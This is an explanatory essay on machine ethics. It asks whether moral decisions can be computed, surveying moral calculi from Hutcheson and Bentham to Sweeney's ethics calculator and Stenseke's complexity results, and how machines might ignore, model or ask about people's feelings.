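# Can Moral Reasoning Be Calculated by Machines? Ignoring Emotion, Modelling It, or Asking People

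## What a moral calculation needs, and where feelings enter it

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy, try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. They call a machine that takes moral considerations into account in its own choices an artificial moral agent, without claiming that it is conscious or could deserve blame. They are motivated by the routine decisions machines already make, such as approving card payments and allocating hospital resources. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 interview, the philosopher Colin Allen complained that most of the machines then making harmful decisions had no means of taking the harm into account.

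Whether a machine can do better depends on how much moral reasoning it can calculate. Allen's co-author Wendell Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), describes the whole field as an enquiry into that question, and he is doubtful: "One cannot reduce ethics to a simple algorithm." Part of the difficulty is that much of what matters to people is how they feel, and feelings such as fear or grief have no ready-made numerical value.

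### The parts of a decision procedure

A decision procedure is a fixed sequence of steps that takes a description of a situation and returns a choice. A typical procedure for moral choices, at least one that looks at consequences, has these parts:

- the options open to whoever is deciding
- the possible outcomes of each option, and how probable each one is
- the people affected
- a measure of what matters to each of those people
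- a rule for combining all of this into a choice

The standard example is the trolley case, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway train will kill five workers unless somebody switches it to a branch line, where it will kill one. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, ask what a driverless train should do here. The calculation covers two options and six people, and if the deaths are certain, every probability is 1. A crude measure scores each death as 1 and each survival as 0. A crude rule then picks the option with fewer deaths, so the train switches to the branch line.

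The
 answer can change when only the probabilities do. If each of the five workers has a 90% chance of jumping clear, while the lone worker has his back to the train and no chance, the expected number of deaths (each possible number of deaths times its probability, added up) is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 on the main line and 1 on the branch. Under the same rule, the train should now stay on the main line.

A decision procedure that gives each option a number for its moral value and picks the highest is a moral calculus. Jeremy Bentham's adding up of pleasures and pains is the classic attempt. In general form:

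V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × F(m₁(o), m₂(o), …, mₙ(o))

Here a is an option and V(a) is its moral value. The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the machine takes option a. The term m₁(o) measures how things go for person 1 in outcome o, m₂(o) does the same for person 2, and so on. F combines these measures into one number. In the train example, each death counted as 1 and the best option had the lowest total. In a moral calculus, the best option has the highest value, so each m is −1 for a death and 0 for a survival, and F is a plain sum.

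Many decision procedures have no such formula. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, for example, rank three commands by priority (don't let humans come to harm, obey humans, preserve yourself) without adding anything up.

Somebody has to make moral choices before the arithmetic starts. Allen and colleagues ask whether we would want the train to take into account that the one person on the branch line is a child. That question is about what to measure, so a faster processor won't answer it. In another variant, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the train's path. The count is still one against five, yet most people would switch the train and, as Wallach reports, only a small percentage say they would push the man. A calculus that counts only deaths has to treat the two cases alike. People may be wrong about one of them, or the count may leave out something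 that matters, and philosophers still argue about which.

The measure is probably the hardest part to fill in. It requires interpersonal comparison, which means judging whether one person's gain or suffering is greater than another's. Fear has no unit for this comparison, whereas years of life seem easy to compare because a year has the same length for everybody. Wallach says a computer following the utilitarian proposal to choose whatever produces the greatest total benefit would need extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions. It would need the psychology to work out what each outcome is worth to the people affected.

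### Three senses of "calculable"

People who argue about whether morality is calculable can mean different things by "calculable", and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

The least demanding meaning is that there is a definite function from situations to verdicts, so that every fully described situation has one right verdict, whether or not anybody can work it out. Existing moral principles often don't define such a function. Allen and colleagues observe that the principles philosophers propose frequently suggest incompatible actions or fail to recommend any. Asimov's laws have the same gap, since if two people give a robot conflicting orders, the command to obey humans doesn't settle which order to follow. This is a good objection to those principles, but it doesn't prove that no definite function exists, because somebody who believes in moral truth can reply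 that we haven't found the right principles yet.

A more demanding meaning is that a machine could compute the function. Some program, given a complete description and enough time and memory, would always stop with the right verdict. A function can be definite without being computable. For example, every computer program either stops eventually or runs forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine which in every case.

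In the most demanding sense, the one an engineer cares about, a moral verdict can be calculated only if a machine can compute it in time from inputs it can actually obtain. Every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, and a fairly short program could find out which by searching every continuation. But the opening position has far too many continuations for any computer to finish the search, even though the board supplies all the inputs. Allen thinks moral calculation lacks both the time and the inputs. He says there isn't enough time to compute all the consequences of an action, "even if one had perfect information", and warns of a "computational black hole", in which a rule requires more information than anyone could gather and process. Better hardware helps with the shortage of time, but it can't supply missing information, such as how frightened a patient is when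 she won't say or doesn't know.

Chess programs beat every human player without computing perfect play, so a machine can be very good at a problem it can't solve exactly. From chess alone, I would argue that the lack of an exact solution is less serious for moral machines than it sounds. But a chess program's designers can see whether it wins or loses, whereas moral verdicts have no agreed measure of success, so it's much harder to know how close an approximation has come. Humans are in the same position. Allen and colleagues ask how a theory that no program can implement could give people enough guidance either.

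### Whose feelings?

Feelings can enter a moral decision in two ways. The feelings of those affected are facts for the decision-maker to weigh, and the m terms in the formula above include them. The feelings of the judge, meaning whoever makes the decision, are emotions such as pity or outrage that are part of how that person reaches a verdict. A designer who asks "does the machine need emotions?" could be asking about either. Allen and colleagues list emotions and "awareness of the affective state of others" as separate items among the mental faculties that might be essential to machine ethics and hard to simulate.

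A machine could take people's feelings into account without having any itself. A hospital program, for example, could ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 and move those with the highest scores up the queue. Similarly, Allen says that a robot needs to re-evaluate an action that makes somebody angry or sad, though it shouldn't change course at every bad reaction. The robot doesn't have to be sad to do this, and Allen worries that people will assume it is. Kismet, a robot at MIT, has a face that displays emotions. Someone who sees such a robot look sad in response to their own sadness may think it has more empathy than it does.

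Someone can also have strong feelings without considering other people's. An enraged judge, for example, may give the defendant's feelings no weight. Allen reports that the roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots could behave more ethically than soldiers on a well-defined battlefield because they wouldn't get angry or scared, though Arkin grants that some sort of emotional guidance is important.

Perhaps you can't recognise fear reliably unless you have been afraid. That is a claim about accuracy, so experimenters can test it by comparing a machine's estimates with what people report about themselves. A separate and deeper worry is that a judge without feelings could get every estimate right and still not grasp why any of it mattered.

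That deeper worry goes back to the eighteenth century. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume asks whether morals come from reason or sentiment. He answers in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense* that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of": to find a character virtuous is to feel a particular kind of satisfaction in contemplating it, with one's own interests set aside. Reason works out what a character trait is likely to lead to, and feeling supplies the approval. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* reads him as holding that purely rational beings with no feelings could not understand the difference between virtue and vice. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, credits reason with the general rules of morality but thinks it absurd to derive our first perceptions of right and wrong from it. Immanuel Kant rejected this approach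 because he held that moral law binds every rational being unconditionally, whereas feelings vary from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* explains his argument that if duty rested on feeling, it would bind the tender-hearted more strongly than everyone else. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant says that a will fully determined by reason chooses only what reason "independent of inclination" recognises as necessary.

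Hume's view seems to leave less room than Kant's for a machine without feelings to make moral judgements, but both views concern the feelings of the judge, and a designer who follows either still has reason to include the suffering of the people affected. Kant thought we have a duty to sympathise actively with others, so his theory doesn't justify leaving their suffering out. On Hume's view, a machine could still do the part that belongs to reason, predicting who will suffer and how badly, while people supply the approval. Feelings as information for a judgement and feelings as the judgement itself are easy to confuse, because both occur in the mind of Hume's ideal spectator. She feels other people's misery or happiness through sympathy, and her own feeling in response is the moral judgement.

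### Writing principles in, or learning from examples

A designer also has to decide where the machine's moral standards will come from. Allen, Smit and Wallach distinguish top-down approaches, bottom-up approaches and hybrids of the two in *Artificial morality* (2005). *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 machines or designs for them, and bases its classification on theirs.

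In top-down design, the designer picks a theory or a set of rules and turns it into software that ranks the options. Allen sees openness as the main advantage, because the moral commitments are written in the rules, which can also be used to explain a decision afterwards. But it's hard to write rules specific enough to apply unambiguously everywhere, and following some rules would require endless calculation.

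In bottom-up design, the machine learns its judgements from examples or experience. Wallach describes a robot that tries various courses of action and receives a reward when its behaviour is morally praiseworthy. Such systems can adapt to new situations with limited information, but once they become complex, often nobody can tell why they produced a particular result. People still choose which behaviour to reward, so the designers' values still influence the system, though less visibly. In 2009, Wallach thought learning algorithms fell far short of what very young children do. That part of his assessment has dated, because he was writing well before large language models, which pick up patterns of moral judgement from enormous quantities of human text.

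Allen favours a hybrid of learned responses and explicit principles. A rule such as "never borrow a tool without asking" has exceptions, and in an emergency borrowing without asking might even be obligatory, so he would train the machine's immediate responses on experience. The machine would then review the results against the explicit principles, and if it detected that it had harmed somebody, it would retrain itself or revise the principles. He admits that this is a very hard problem.

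### Ignoring, modelling or asking

Choosing between top-down and bottom-up design doesn't settle how a machine should treat the feelings of the people affected. A written rule can include a term for fear, and a learned system can overlook fear if its training examples never mention it. With either design, the designer has three basic options: ignore feelings, model them, or ask people about them.

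The designer can ignore feelings and calculate with what is easier to count. This is simple and consistent, but it isn't neutral, since leaving fear out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. The designer can also have the machine model feelings by estimating them from what has happened to a person or from signs such as their face, voice and words, though the estimate may be wrong. Or the designer can have the machine ask the people affected how they feel, ask a wider public how much such feelings should count, or hand the decision to a person, which is known as deferral. People's answers can be mistaken or prejudiced too, and sometimes there's no time to get them.

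To compare the options, suppose one kidney is available for two patients. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from it. Patient B would gain 14, is in acute fear and has a young child. Suppose also that these gains are certain, so the calculation needs no probabilities, and that the rule is to give the kidney to whoever gains the most years. A leads by 6 years. B's fear has not yet been given a number, and the child is not on the list of people affected unless the designer adds them.

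## Formulas for adding up moral value

People have been trying to put numbers on moral value for three hundred years. Most of their formulas use only multiplication and addition. They differ in what goes into the sum and in who decides how much each item counts.

### Virtue and pleasure as quantities

The Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), wrote some of the earliest moral equations. On the title page, Hutcheson announced an "Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality". His basic equation is:

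M = B × A

In Hutcheson's formula M = B × A, M is the "moment of good", or the amount of public good somebody produces, B is their benevolence and A is their ability. Dividing by A gives B = M/A, so your virtue is the good you do as a share of the good you could have done. If a poor woman can do only 2 units of good and does both, she scores 1, which for Hutcheson is perfect virtue. A rich man who could do 100 units and does 10 scores 0.1, although he has done five times as much good as she has.

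Hutcheson then corrects for self-interest, which he writes as I. The formula becomes B = (M − I)/A for someone who acts partly for their own profit, and B = (M + I)/A for someone who acts against their own interest. If the rich man acted partly for 4 units of private gain, his score drops to (10 − 4)/100 = 0.06.

These equations grade people, but Hutcheson has a separate rule for choosing between actions, which is what a machine has to do. If two actions make each person equally happy, the better one reaches more people, and if they reach equal numbers, the better one produces more happiness. The best action therefore produces "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". This is nearly a moral calculus based on simple addition, but he immediately qualifies it. The "Dignity, or moral Importance of Persons" can make up for smaller numbers, and the same gift does more good to somebody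 in greater need. He gives no figures for dignity or need. He also concedes that we have to judge benevolence by external marks, since people "do not see into each others Hearts". He removed the algebra from the fourth edition in 1738.

Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed in 1780, published in 1789), dropped the agent's virtue and counted the pleasures and pains of everyone affected. Bentham lists seven "circumstances" that make a pleasure or pain greater or smaller:

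- intensity
- duration
- certainty or uncertainty
- propinquity or remoteness, meaning how soon it comes
- fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow
- purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind won't follow
- extent, "the number of persons to whom it extends"

Bentham also sets out the steps of the calculation. Someone judging an act starts with one of the people it affects most directly and values each pleasure it produces at first, then each pain, then the pleasures and pains that come later. They subtract the total for the pains from the total for the pleasures, and the result is the act's good or bad tendency for that person. They then repeat this for everybody concerned, add up the good tendencies and the bad ones, and take the overall balance. Fecundity and purity need no separate factors, because the sum already includes the later pleasures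 and pains.

Bentham didn't give a unit for intensity or say how to combine intensity with duration. He also didn't expect anyone to do the whole calculation each time: "It is not to be expected that this process should be strictly pursued". He wanted people to keep the process in mind, and thought their judgements would become more exact the more closely they followed it.

He defends the method by arguing that people already reason this way about property. Buyers pay more for land if they will hold it for longer, get it sooner or are surer of getting it. But he adds that nobody pricing an estate thinks about how intense the pleasure it brings will be, because that depends on what each owner does with it. So the comparison supports calculating with time and probability, but it doesn't help with how strongly somebody feels, which is the part a moral machine most needs.

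### A unit for pleasure, and a way to compare people

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth tried to supply the unit. Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), treated pleasure as a quantity to maximise, and he reprinted the essay with slight changes in his book *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). Edgeworth asks his readers to imagine a "hedonimeter", which would be "a psychophysical machine, continually registering the height of pleasure experienced by an individual". A needle rises and falls with the person's pleasure and traces a curve on a surface that moves past at a steady speed. The happiness between two times is the area under the curve:

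H = ∫ p(t) dt, from t₁ to t₂

Here p(t) is the intensity of pleasure at time t. When intensity is steady, the area is intensity times duration, so one hour at intensity 3 followed by two hours at intensity 1 gives 3 + 2 = 5. This settles how to combine intensity with duration, which Bentham left open.

Nobody had such an instrument, and Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, set out to show that "Mathematical reasoning without numerical data" is possible. If each extra pound brings a person a little less pleasure than the last, and everybody is alike, then dividing a fixed sum of money equally produces the most pleasure, whatever the exact figures are. The conclusion depends heavily on everybody being alike. Edgeworth believed that some people have a greater capacity for happiness than others, and was willing to give them a larger share.

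The economist William Stanley Jevons, reviewing Edgeworth's book in 1881, described its central conception as "Man as a pleasure-machine" and thought the great difficulty was that society is an aggregate of such machines. Part of this difficulty is measuring two people's pleasure on the same scale. Edgeworth took the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as the unit, and counted every such increase as equal, whoever has it. But then a person who notices finer differences has more units between misery and bliss, and so counts for more in the total. We cannot establish by measurement that this is the right way to compare people.

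Lionel Robbins made this into a general objection in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that we can observe that somebody prefers one thing to another, and how much they would give up for it, but no observation shows that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. In a 1938 comment he retold a story about an official who explained Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he didn't see how to prove him wrong as a matter of fact. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is a moral assumption, which he was happy to make so long as nobody presented it as a scientific finding.

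Economists usually work out a person's utility, a number for how much they want an outcome, from the gambles they would accept. The gambles don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so multiplying all of a person's utilities by 10 doesn't change any prediction about what that person will choose. But it can change which policy has the highest total. Suppose Ann's utilities for two policies, X and Y, are 3 and 1, and Bob's are 1 and 2. Adding them up, X wins by 4 to 3. If Bob's numbers are multiplied by 10, his preferences stay the same, but Y wins by 21 to 13.

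John Harsanyi replied in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Part of his reply is a theorem. Assume that each person's preferences over gambles are consistent in the standard sense, that society's preferences are too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everybody in it is. Then the value of an outcome to society must be a weighted sum:

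W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is person 1's utility, w₁ is the weight on it, and so on. If you accept the assumptions, this is a strong result about the rule for combining people's measures (F in the general formula), but it doesn't determine the weights. To set those, Harsanyi has us imagine being in another person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing. He also argues that if two people are alike in everything we can observe, we have no good reason to suppose a hidden difference in how much they enjoy things. We reject unobservable differences of this kind everywhere else in science.

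That seems a fair answer to the Brahmin, who offered no evidence beyond his caste. It's less useful when people clearly differ and a designer needs a number. In the kidney example, where patient A leads by 6 years, two sincere people can imagine patient B's fear as carefully as Harsanyi asks. If one thinks the fear should count for 4 years and the other thinks 8, they will give the kidney to different patients.

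### Programs that do the sums

In 2004 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, working with Chris Armen, described a program called Jeremy that calculates a Bentham-style sum. For each option, the user lists the people affected and enters the intensity of each person's pleasure or displeasure (from 2 to −2), how many days it lasts and how probable it is. Jeremy multiplies the three numbers for each person, adds the results and recommends the option with the highest total.

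Suppose an act gives two people pleasure of intensity 2 for 3 days, with probability 0.5, and gives one person pain of intensity 1 for 4 days, with certainty. The total is:

2 × (2 × 3 × 0.5) − (1 × 4 × 1) = 6 − 4 = +2

If doing nothing scores 0, the program recommends the act. But someone first had to rate the pleasure as 2 and the pain as 1. Jeremy also counts one person's 2 as equal to another's, which assumes an answer to Robbins's problem.

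The Andersons thought a sum of pleasures leaves out too much, including justice and what people deserve. Their next program, W.D., is based on the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that a stronger one can override any of them. The user rates how far each option satisfies or violates each duty. W.D. multiplies the ratings by weights, adds up the results, and adjusts the weights when a trainer disagrees with its answer.

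In *MedEthEx* (2006), the Andersons and Armen applied the idea to medical ethics. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and a health worker has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker has duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. The possible ratings on these duties produce 18 cases of this kind. The program learned a rule from ethicists' verdicts on four of them, and the rule gave the answer ethicists agreed on in the other 14. Under this rule, the worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or lose a great deal of good. The rule sets minimum differences between the two options on each duty, so it no longer needs a single ratio for trading autonomy against health.

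Learning the weights from ethicists is better than having a programmer make them up alone, and anybody can read the rule and dispute it. Still, the test was easy, because it covered 18 cases of a single dilemma and ethicists agree on all of them. A person also has to rate every new case, and deciding whether a refusal is "fully autonomous" can be the hardest part of the problem. Other researchers have learned weights from the general public instead.

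Caspar Oesterheld, in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2016), shows how one could in principle do without anybody entering the ratings. Preference utilitarians judge an outcome by how well it satisfies the preferences of everyone who has any. Oesterheld models the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. No cell carries a label such as "person" or "wants". For each pattern in the grid, he uses Bayesian inference to estimate how probable it is that the pattern is an agent with a particular set of preferences, given how it behaves. In outline, the value of a whole history h of the grid is:

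V(h) = Σₛ Σᵤ P(u | s) × u(h)

The sums run over every pattern s and every possible utility function u, and P(u | s) is the probability that s has the preferences u describes. The formula takes physics as input and gives a moral value as output, which makes it much more complete than Jeremy. Oesterheld says it isn't immediately applicable, and one obvious reason is the number of patterns and utility functions to go through. The problem of Ann and Bob also arises again, because the total depends on the scale of each u.

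### Sweeney's ethics calculator

Sean Sweeney (2023) posted *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI* on LessWrong, a discussion forum. He proposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities, should pick whatever maximises expected long-term value in the world. He defined value as support for life and for "net 'positive' experiences".

The calculator works from lists of "value destructions" and "value builds", which are basic kinds of loss and gain. More complicated events are combinations of these. Arson, for example, involves at least a violation of property rights and the destruction of property, and may also involve pain, lasting injury or death. By March 2024 Sweeney had merged the two lists into one with 55 entries, including emotional pain, somebody dying, a plant dying, "errors of thought", helping others and setting a good example.

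For each option, the AI lists the gains and losses, estimates the parameters that set their weights, and adds everything up. It then removes any effects that the people concerned wouldn't want it to count. In Sweeney's example, flipping a switch kills one person, but leaving it alone gives everyone in the world a pinch. He expects many people wouldn't want their pinch counted as a reason for someone to die. The AI also includes what it plans to do afterwards, so that a surgeon's first cut doesn't look like an assault. Finally, it compares the options' totals.

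Sweeney says he chose the weights by "feel", to match his own ethical intuitions. He wants rights to weigh heavily, so that an AGI doesn't violate them on a massive scale for the "greater good". He also sets the scale for pleasure at least 1,000 times lower than the scale for pain, because he thinks we wouldn't care about ethics at all without pain and suffering. Weighting pain 1,000 times more heavily in the sum above is enough alone to change the total from 6 − 4 = +2 to 6 − 4,000 = −3,994. Any factor above 1.5 would reverse the recommendation.

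Sweeney (2024), in *Developing a calculable conscience for AI*, gives his most detailed formula, for the weight of violating someone's right to life:

w = 1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) / (1 + 9,999 × h)

Here h is how far the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and c is how far they are to blame for being there. He measures w in units of roughly one typical life, and letting one person die counts as 1. People who endanger others through extreme carelessness or malice get high values of h and c, which shrink their rights:

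| Person the AI might kill | h | c | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody in no danger | 0 | any | 1,000,000 |
| Somebody in full danger, through no fault of their own | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| A highly distracted driver about to hit a pedestrian | 0.99 | 0.98 | about 3 |
| Somebody with premeditated bad intent | 1 | 0.99999 | 0.001 |

Sweeney imagines an AI that can take control of the distracted driver's car and swerve it into a barrier. The AI shouldn't injure the driver to spare one pedestrian, since 3 is more than 1, but it should do so to spare four. He found the values of h and c for the driver by asking himself how many innocent people it felt right to let die before killing someone that careless. The formula therefore reproduces his intuition about the case he used to set those values, though its results for other cases could surprise him.

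Sweeney accepts this. He thinks the test is whether one set of weights gives sensible answers across a wide range of situations, and he believes the weights can't change much before the answers become obviously wrong. Putting intuitions into numbers has the advantage of exposing contradictions that stay hidden in conversation. But people disagree about which answers are sensible. Sweeney thinks a bystander shouldn't turn the runaway train onto the branch line, because that violates the lone worker's rights, whereas letting the five die violates nobody's. Most people say they would turn it. A designer who agreed with them could keep Sweeney's code, change a few constants and build a machine that turns the train.

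One commenter on LessWrong complained that the program was a set of "hard-coded suggestively-named variables" with nothing to connect them to reality. A variable called `emotional_pain`, for example, doesn't detect anybody's pain. Sweeney replied that the first AGIs probably won't be able to work out a consistent system of ethics for themselves, so it would help to have one ready, which an AGI could later connect to its own picture of the world. He also plans to use machine learning to recognise the gains and losses in a situation and estimate the parameters. This division of labour is reasonable, but the part he hasn't built would have to do most of the moral reasoning, because it would have to estimate reliably how much someone is suffering and how far they are to blame for it.

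Another commenter guessed that the shortest program to capture human values decently would take up terabytes, with a plausible lower limit of a few gigabytes, about the size of the human genome. Sweeney's list and equations fit on a few pages. The commenter thought a rough approximation could still be useful, but that an AI pushing hard to maximise it would be prone to exploit its errors. Sweeney agreed that the task is extremely challenging and said he was aiming for a rough approximation.

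The commenter also suggested testing whether the calculator could predict the damages that courts award for different injuries. Sweeney had looked only at criminal sentences, and didn't expect a first version based on his own values to agree with the courts particularly well.

### Ranks in place of weights

Later in 2024, Sweeney changed the design after noticing that if every wrong has a finite weight, enough small benefits will outweigh any of them. For example, creating enough happy people would justify torturing somebody, and giving torture a larger weight would only raise the number of happy people required. Likewise, if a killing weighs 1,000,000 and a pinch 0.001, a billion pinches equal one killing, and one more pinch makes the killing the better option.

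His "conscience calculator" therefore sorts wrongs into two ranks, plus a group too minor to count. No number of lower-rank wrongs, such as lying, stealing or causing inconvenience, can outweigh one upper-rank wrong, such as murder, torture or child abuse. The calculator's job is also more limited, because the AI pursues whatever goal its user gives it and the calculator only steers it towards a plan that involves no wrongs or, if every plan involves some, the plan with the least serious ones.

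The ranks affect how much weight the machine gives people's feelings. Contributing to somebody's emotional pain is a lower-rank wrong, and so is failing to help a person in major emotional pain right in front of you. Failing to help with minor emotional pain doesn't count at all. So outside special cases such as child abuse, no amount of grief or fear could outweigh a single upper-rank wrong. Sweeney based this ranking on his own conscience, and a person who has lived through severe depression might well rank emotional pain higher.

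Strict ranks also work badly for risk. Every car journey carries some chance of killing someone, so if even a tiny chance of an upper-rank wrong outranked everything below it, the AI could never drive anybody to work. Sweeney therefore applies the ranks only to "sure things" and lets the AI weigh mere risks against benefits. But he hadn't yet settled how much benefit justifies how much risk, or how likely a death must be to count as sure. Real decisions nearly always involve risk, so most of them still need the exchange rates that the ranks were supposed to remove.

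### Values with no common scale

A ranked system can still compare every pair of options, but some philosophers think that certain values can't always be ranked against each other. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. One of his examples is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

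The usual argument that such options aren't tied involves improving one of them slightly. Suppose you can't say whether A or B should get the kidney, and then learn that A would gain 20 years and one month instead of 20 years. If the two options had been exactly equal, the extra month would settle it in A's favour, but most people who were torn before would still be torn. So the options weren't equal. If neither was better than the other, no pair of numbers can represent them, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

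This would be a serious problem for any moral calculus, which gives each option one number. Defenders can reply that we are torn because we don't know the true values precisely enough, just as you may be unable to say which of two distant hills is higher even after somebody adds a metre of soil to one. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, thinks "better than" is often vague in these cases, as "bald" is. Ruth Chang thinks the options are comparable, but in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

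The reply from ignorance is hard to rule out, but it doesn't help a designer much, because a machine that needs an exact value for B's fear can't use one that nobody can find. A program can avoid the single number by keeping separate scores for years of life, fear and whatever else matters, and rejecting an option only if another beats it on every score. In the kidney case, this would rule out neither patient, since A scores higher on years of life and B on fear, so somebody would still have to choose between them.

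## Limits on what can be computed or written as rules

Even if somebody settled how many years of life B's fear is worth, and did the same for everything else that matters to anyone, the machine would still have to find the best option. For one kidney and two patients, this takes a single subtraction. Other decisions have so many options, or such complicated consequences, that no computer could finish the calculation.

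### Easy, hard and impossible problems

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows as the problem gets bigger. A problem is tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in its size n, such as 5n or n². Finding the patient with the highest pain score in a list of n patients is tractable, because a program only has to look at each score once.

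The number of possible combinations grows much faster. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) uses a salad bar to show why each combination has to be judged as a whole, since ingredients that taste good separately can taste awful together. Actions can also affect each other's value. Sending doctors to a disaster area may achieve little without medicine, and sending medicine may achieve little without doctors. If a relief agency has 30 possible actions and can carry out any set of them, it has 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 sets to compare, excluding the option of doing nothing. A computer that compares a billion sets a second needs about a second for this, but every extra action doubles the work. At that speed, 60 actions take about 37 years and 90 take about 39 billion years.

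For some problems, a proposed solution is quick to check but may be very slow to find. A clinic might ask whether some set of treatments on its waiting list costs exactly its budget. Adding up the costs of a proposed set is quick, but no known method finds such a set quickly for every list. Computer scientists call the class of yes-or-no problems with quickly checkable solutions NP, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in that class. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

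A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The best-known example is Turing's problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. "Undecidable" and "NP-hard" both describe a problem as a whole, and many of its individual cases may be easy.

### Working out consequences

Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. Stenseke first makes this as easy as possible by imagining an oracle that instantly reports how good the outcome of any plan would be. Finding the best of 30 single actions then takes 30 questions. If the machine may also choose pairs, it takes 465 questions, or 900 if the order matters (a building should be evacuated before it is demolished). These numbers are manageable, but they grow much faster if the machine may combine any number of actions. Ten actions then require 1,023 questions, or 9,864,100 if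 the order matters.

Without the oracle, the machine also has to predict what its actions will cause. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, with probabilities attached. Stenseke draws one for the runaway trolley, with variables for whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether enough operators are at work and how stressed they are. The machine might use the network to calculate how likely a collision is on a public holiday. This calculation is tractable if each event depends only on the one before it, but NP-hard for networks with arbitrary connections. Finding an answer within a guaranteed margin of error is also NP-hard for those networks. A designer can remove connections to make the calculation tractable, but if staffing does depend on holidays, removing that connection leaves out a real source of risk.

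The world also changes in places the machine isn't observing. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where each child left alone may get up to mischief that nobody sees. Deciding how to divide the babysitters' attention is intractable in general, and so is guaranteeing an approximate solution. If a machine observes only part of its surroundings and has to plan for an unlimited future, finding the best plan is undecidable.

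Consequentialists can reply, as Bentham did, that they never expected anyone to do the whole calculation. Stenseke notes that they offer their principle as a standard for judging actions, not as a procedure. This protects the theory, but a machine's designer still needs a procedure. If the designer uses a shortcut, somebody has to show that its results are close enough to what the standard requires, which they may be unable to calculate.

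### Following rules

Rules seem to need much less computation. Stenseke cites a 2020 analysis by Lindner and colleagues, who found that a program can check whether a plan breaks a duty in time proportional to the plan's size, whereas the utilitarian check is intractable. A rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" takes almost no time to apply, but the machine has to recognise X, and Y has to be the right response every time X occurs.

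A machine could apply the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", by checking each action against its own preferences. But a judge who followed that version and didn't want to go to prison could never send anybody there. The machine could instead check each action against everyone else's preferences. With two possible actions, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, Stenseke counts 80 billion checks, which a computer doing a billion a second would finish in 80 seconds. The harder part would be finding out what 8 billion people want and how each action affects them, which the machine would have to do first.

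Machines that reason with many rules usually need a formal logic, such as deontic logic, which has symbols for "obligatory" and "permitted". In many of the logics researchers use for this, working out whether a statement is always true or can ever be true is intractable, and in one logic about who brings about what, it is undecidable. Governatori and colleagues built a tractable version in 2013, but it can express only simple statements about what is obligatory or permitted. Logicians also still disagree about an older puzzle, which is how one command can follow from another. A valid argument passes truth from its premises to its conclusion, but a command such as "love your neighbour" seems to be neither true nor false.

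The machine must also interpret the words in its rules. For a driverless car, "do not harm others" mostly means not hitting them, but a classroom robot could harm a child in many other ways, such as embarrassing her in front of her friends. Words such as "generous" and "selfish" both describe behaviour and judge it. Stenseke draws an analogy with results about undecidable properties of programs to suggest that a moral language can't be decidable while people disagree about its terms. The analogy seems weak, because two people can disagree about "selfish" even if a simple program could reproduce how each of them uses the word.

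Other people's choices make the problem harder, because they may be trying to predict the machine while it tries to predict them. If the machine considers four models of the other agents at each level and reasons four levels deep (what I think you think I think, and so on), it has 4⁴ = 256 planning problems to solve, each intractable in general. Shared signals such as traffic lights can make this easier by letting people coordinate without working out each other's strategies. Finding an arrangement in which everybody has a reason to obey the signal is tractable, but finding the one with the greatest total benefit is usually NP-hard. Stenseke suggests designing institutions in which good behaviour is easy to compute, which may be more realistic than building a machine that can cope with any institution.

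### Learning virtue from examples

Virtue ethics is about character, and its followers think people acquire moral wisdom through experience. Stenseke looks at learning from examples, the part that seems most suitable for a machine, and doesn't try to compute a whole character. A machine might learn from actions that people have labelled courageous or not, and then try to classify new ones.

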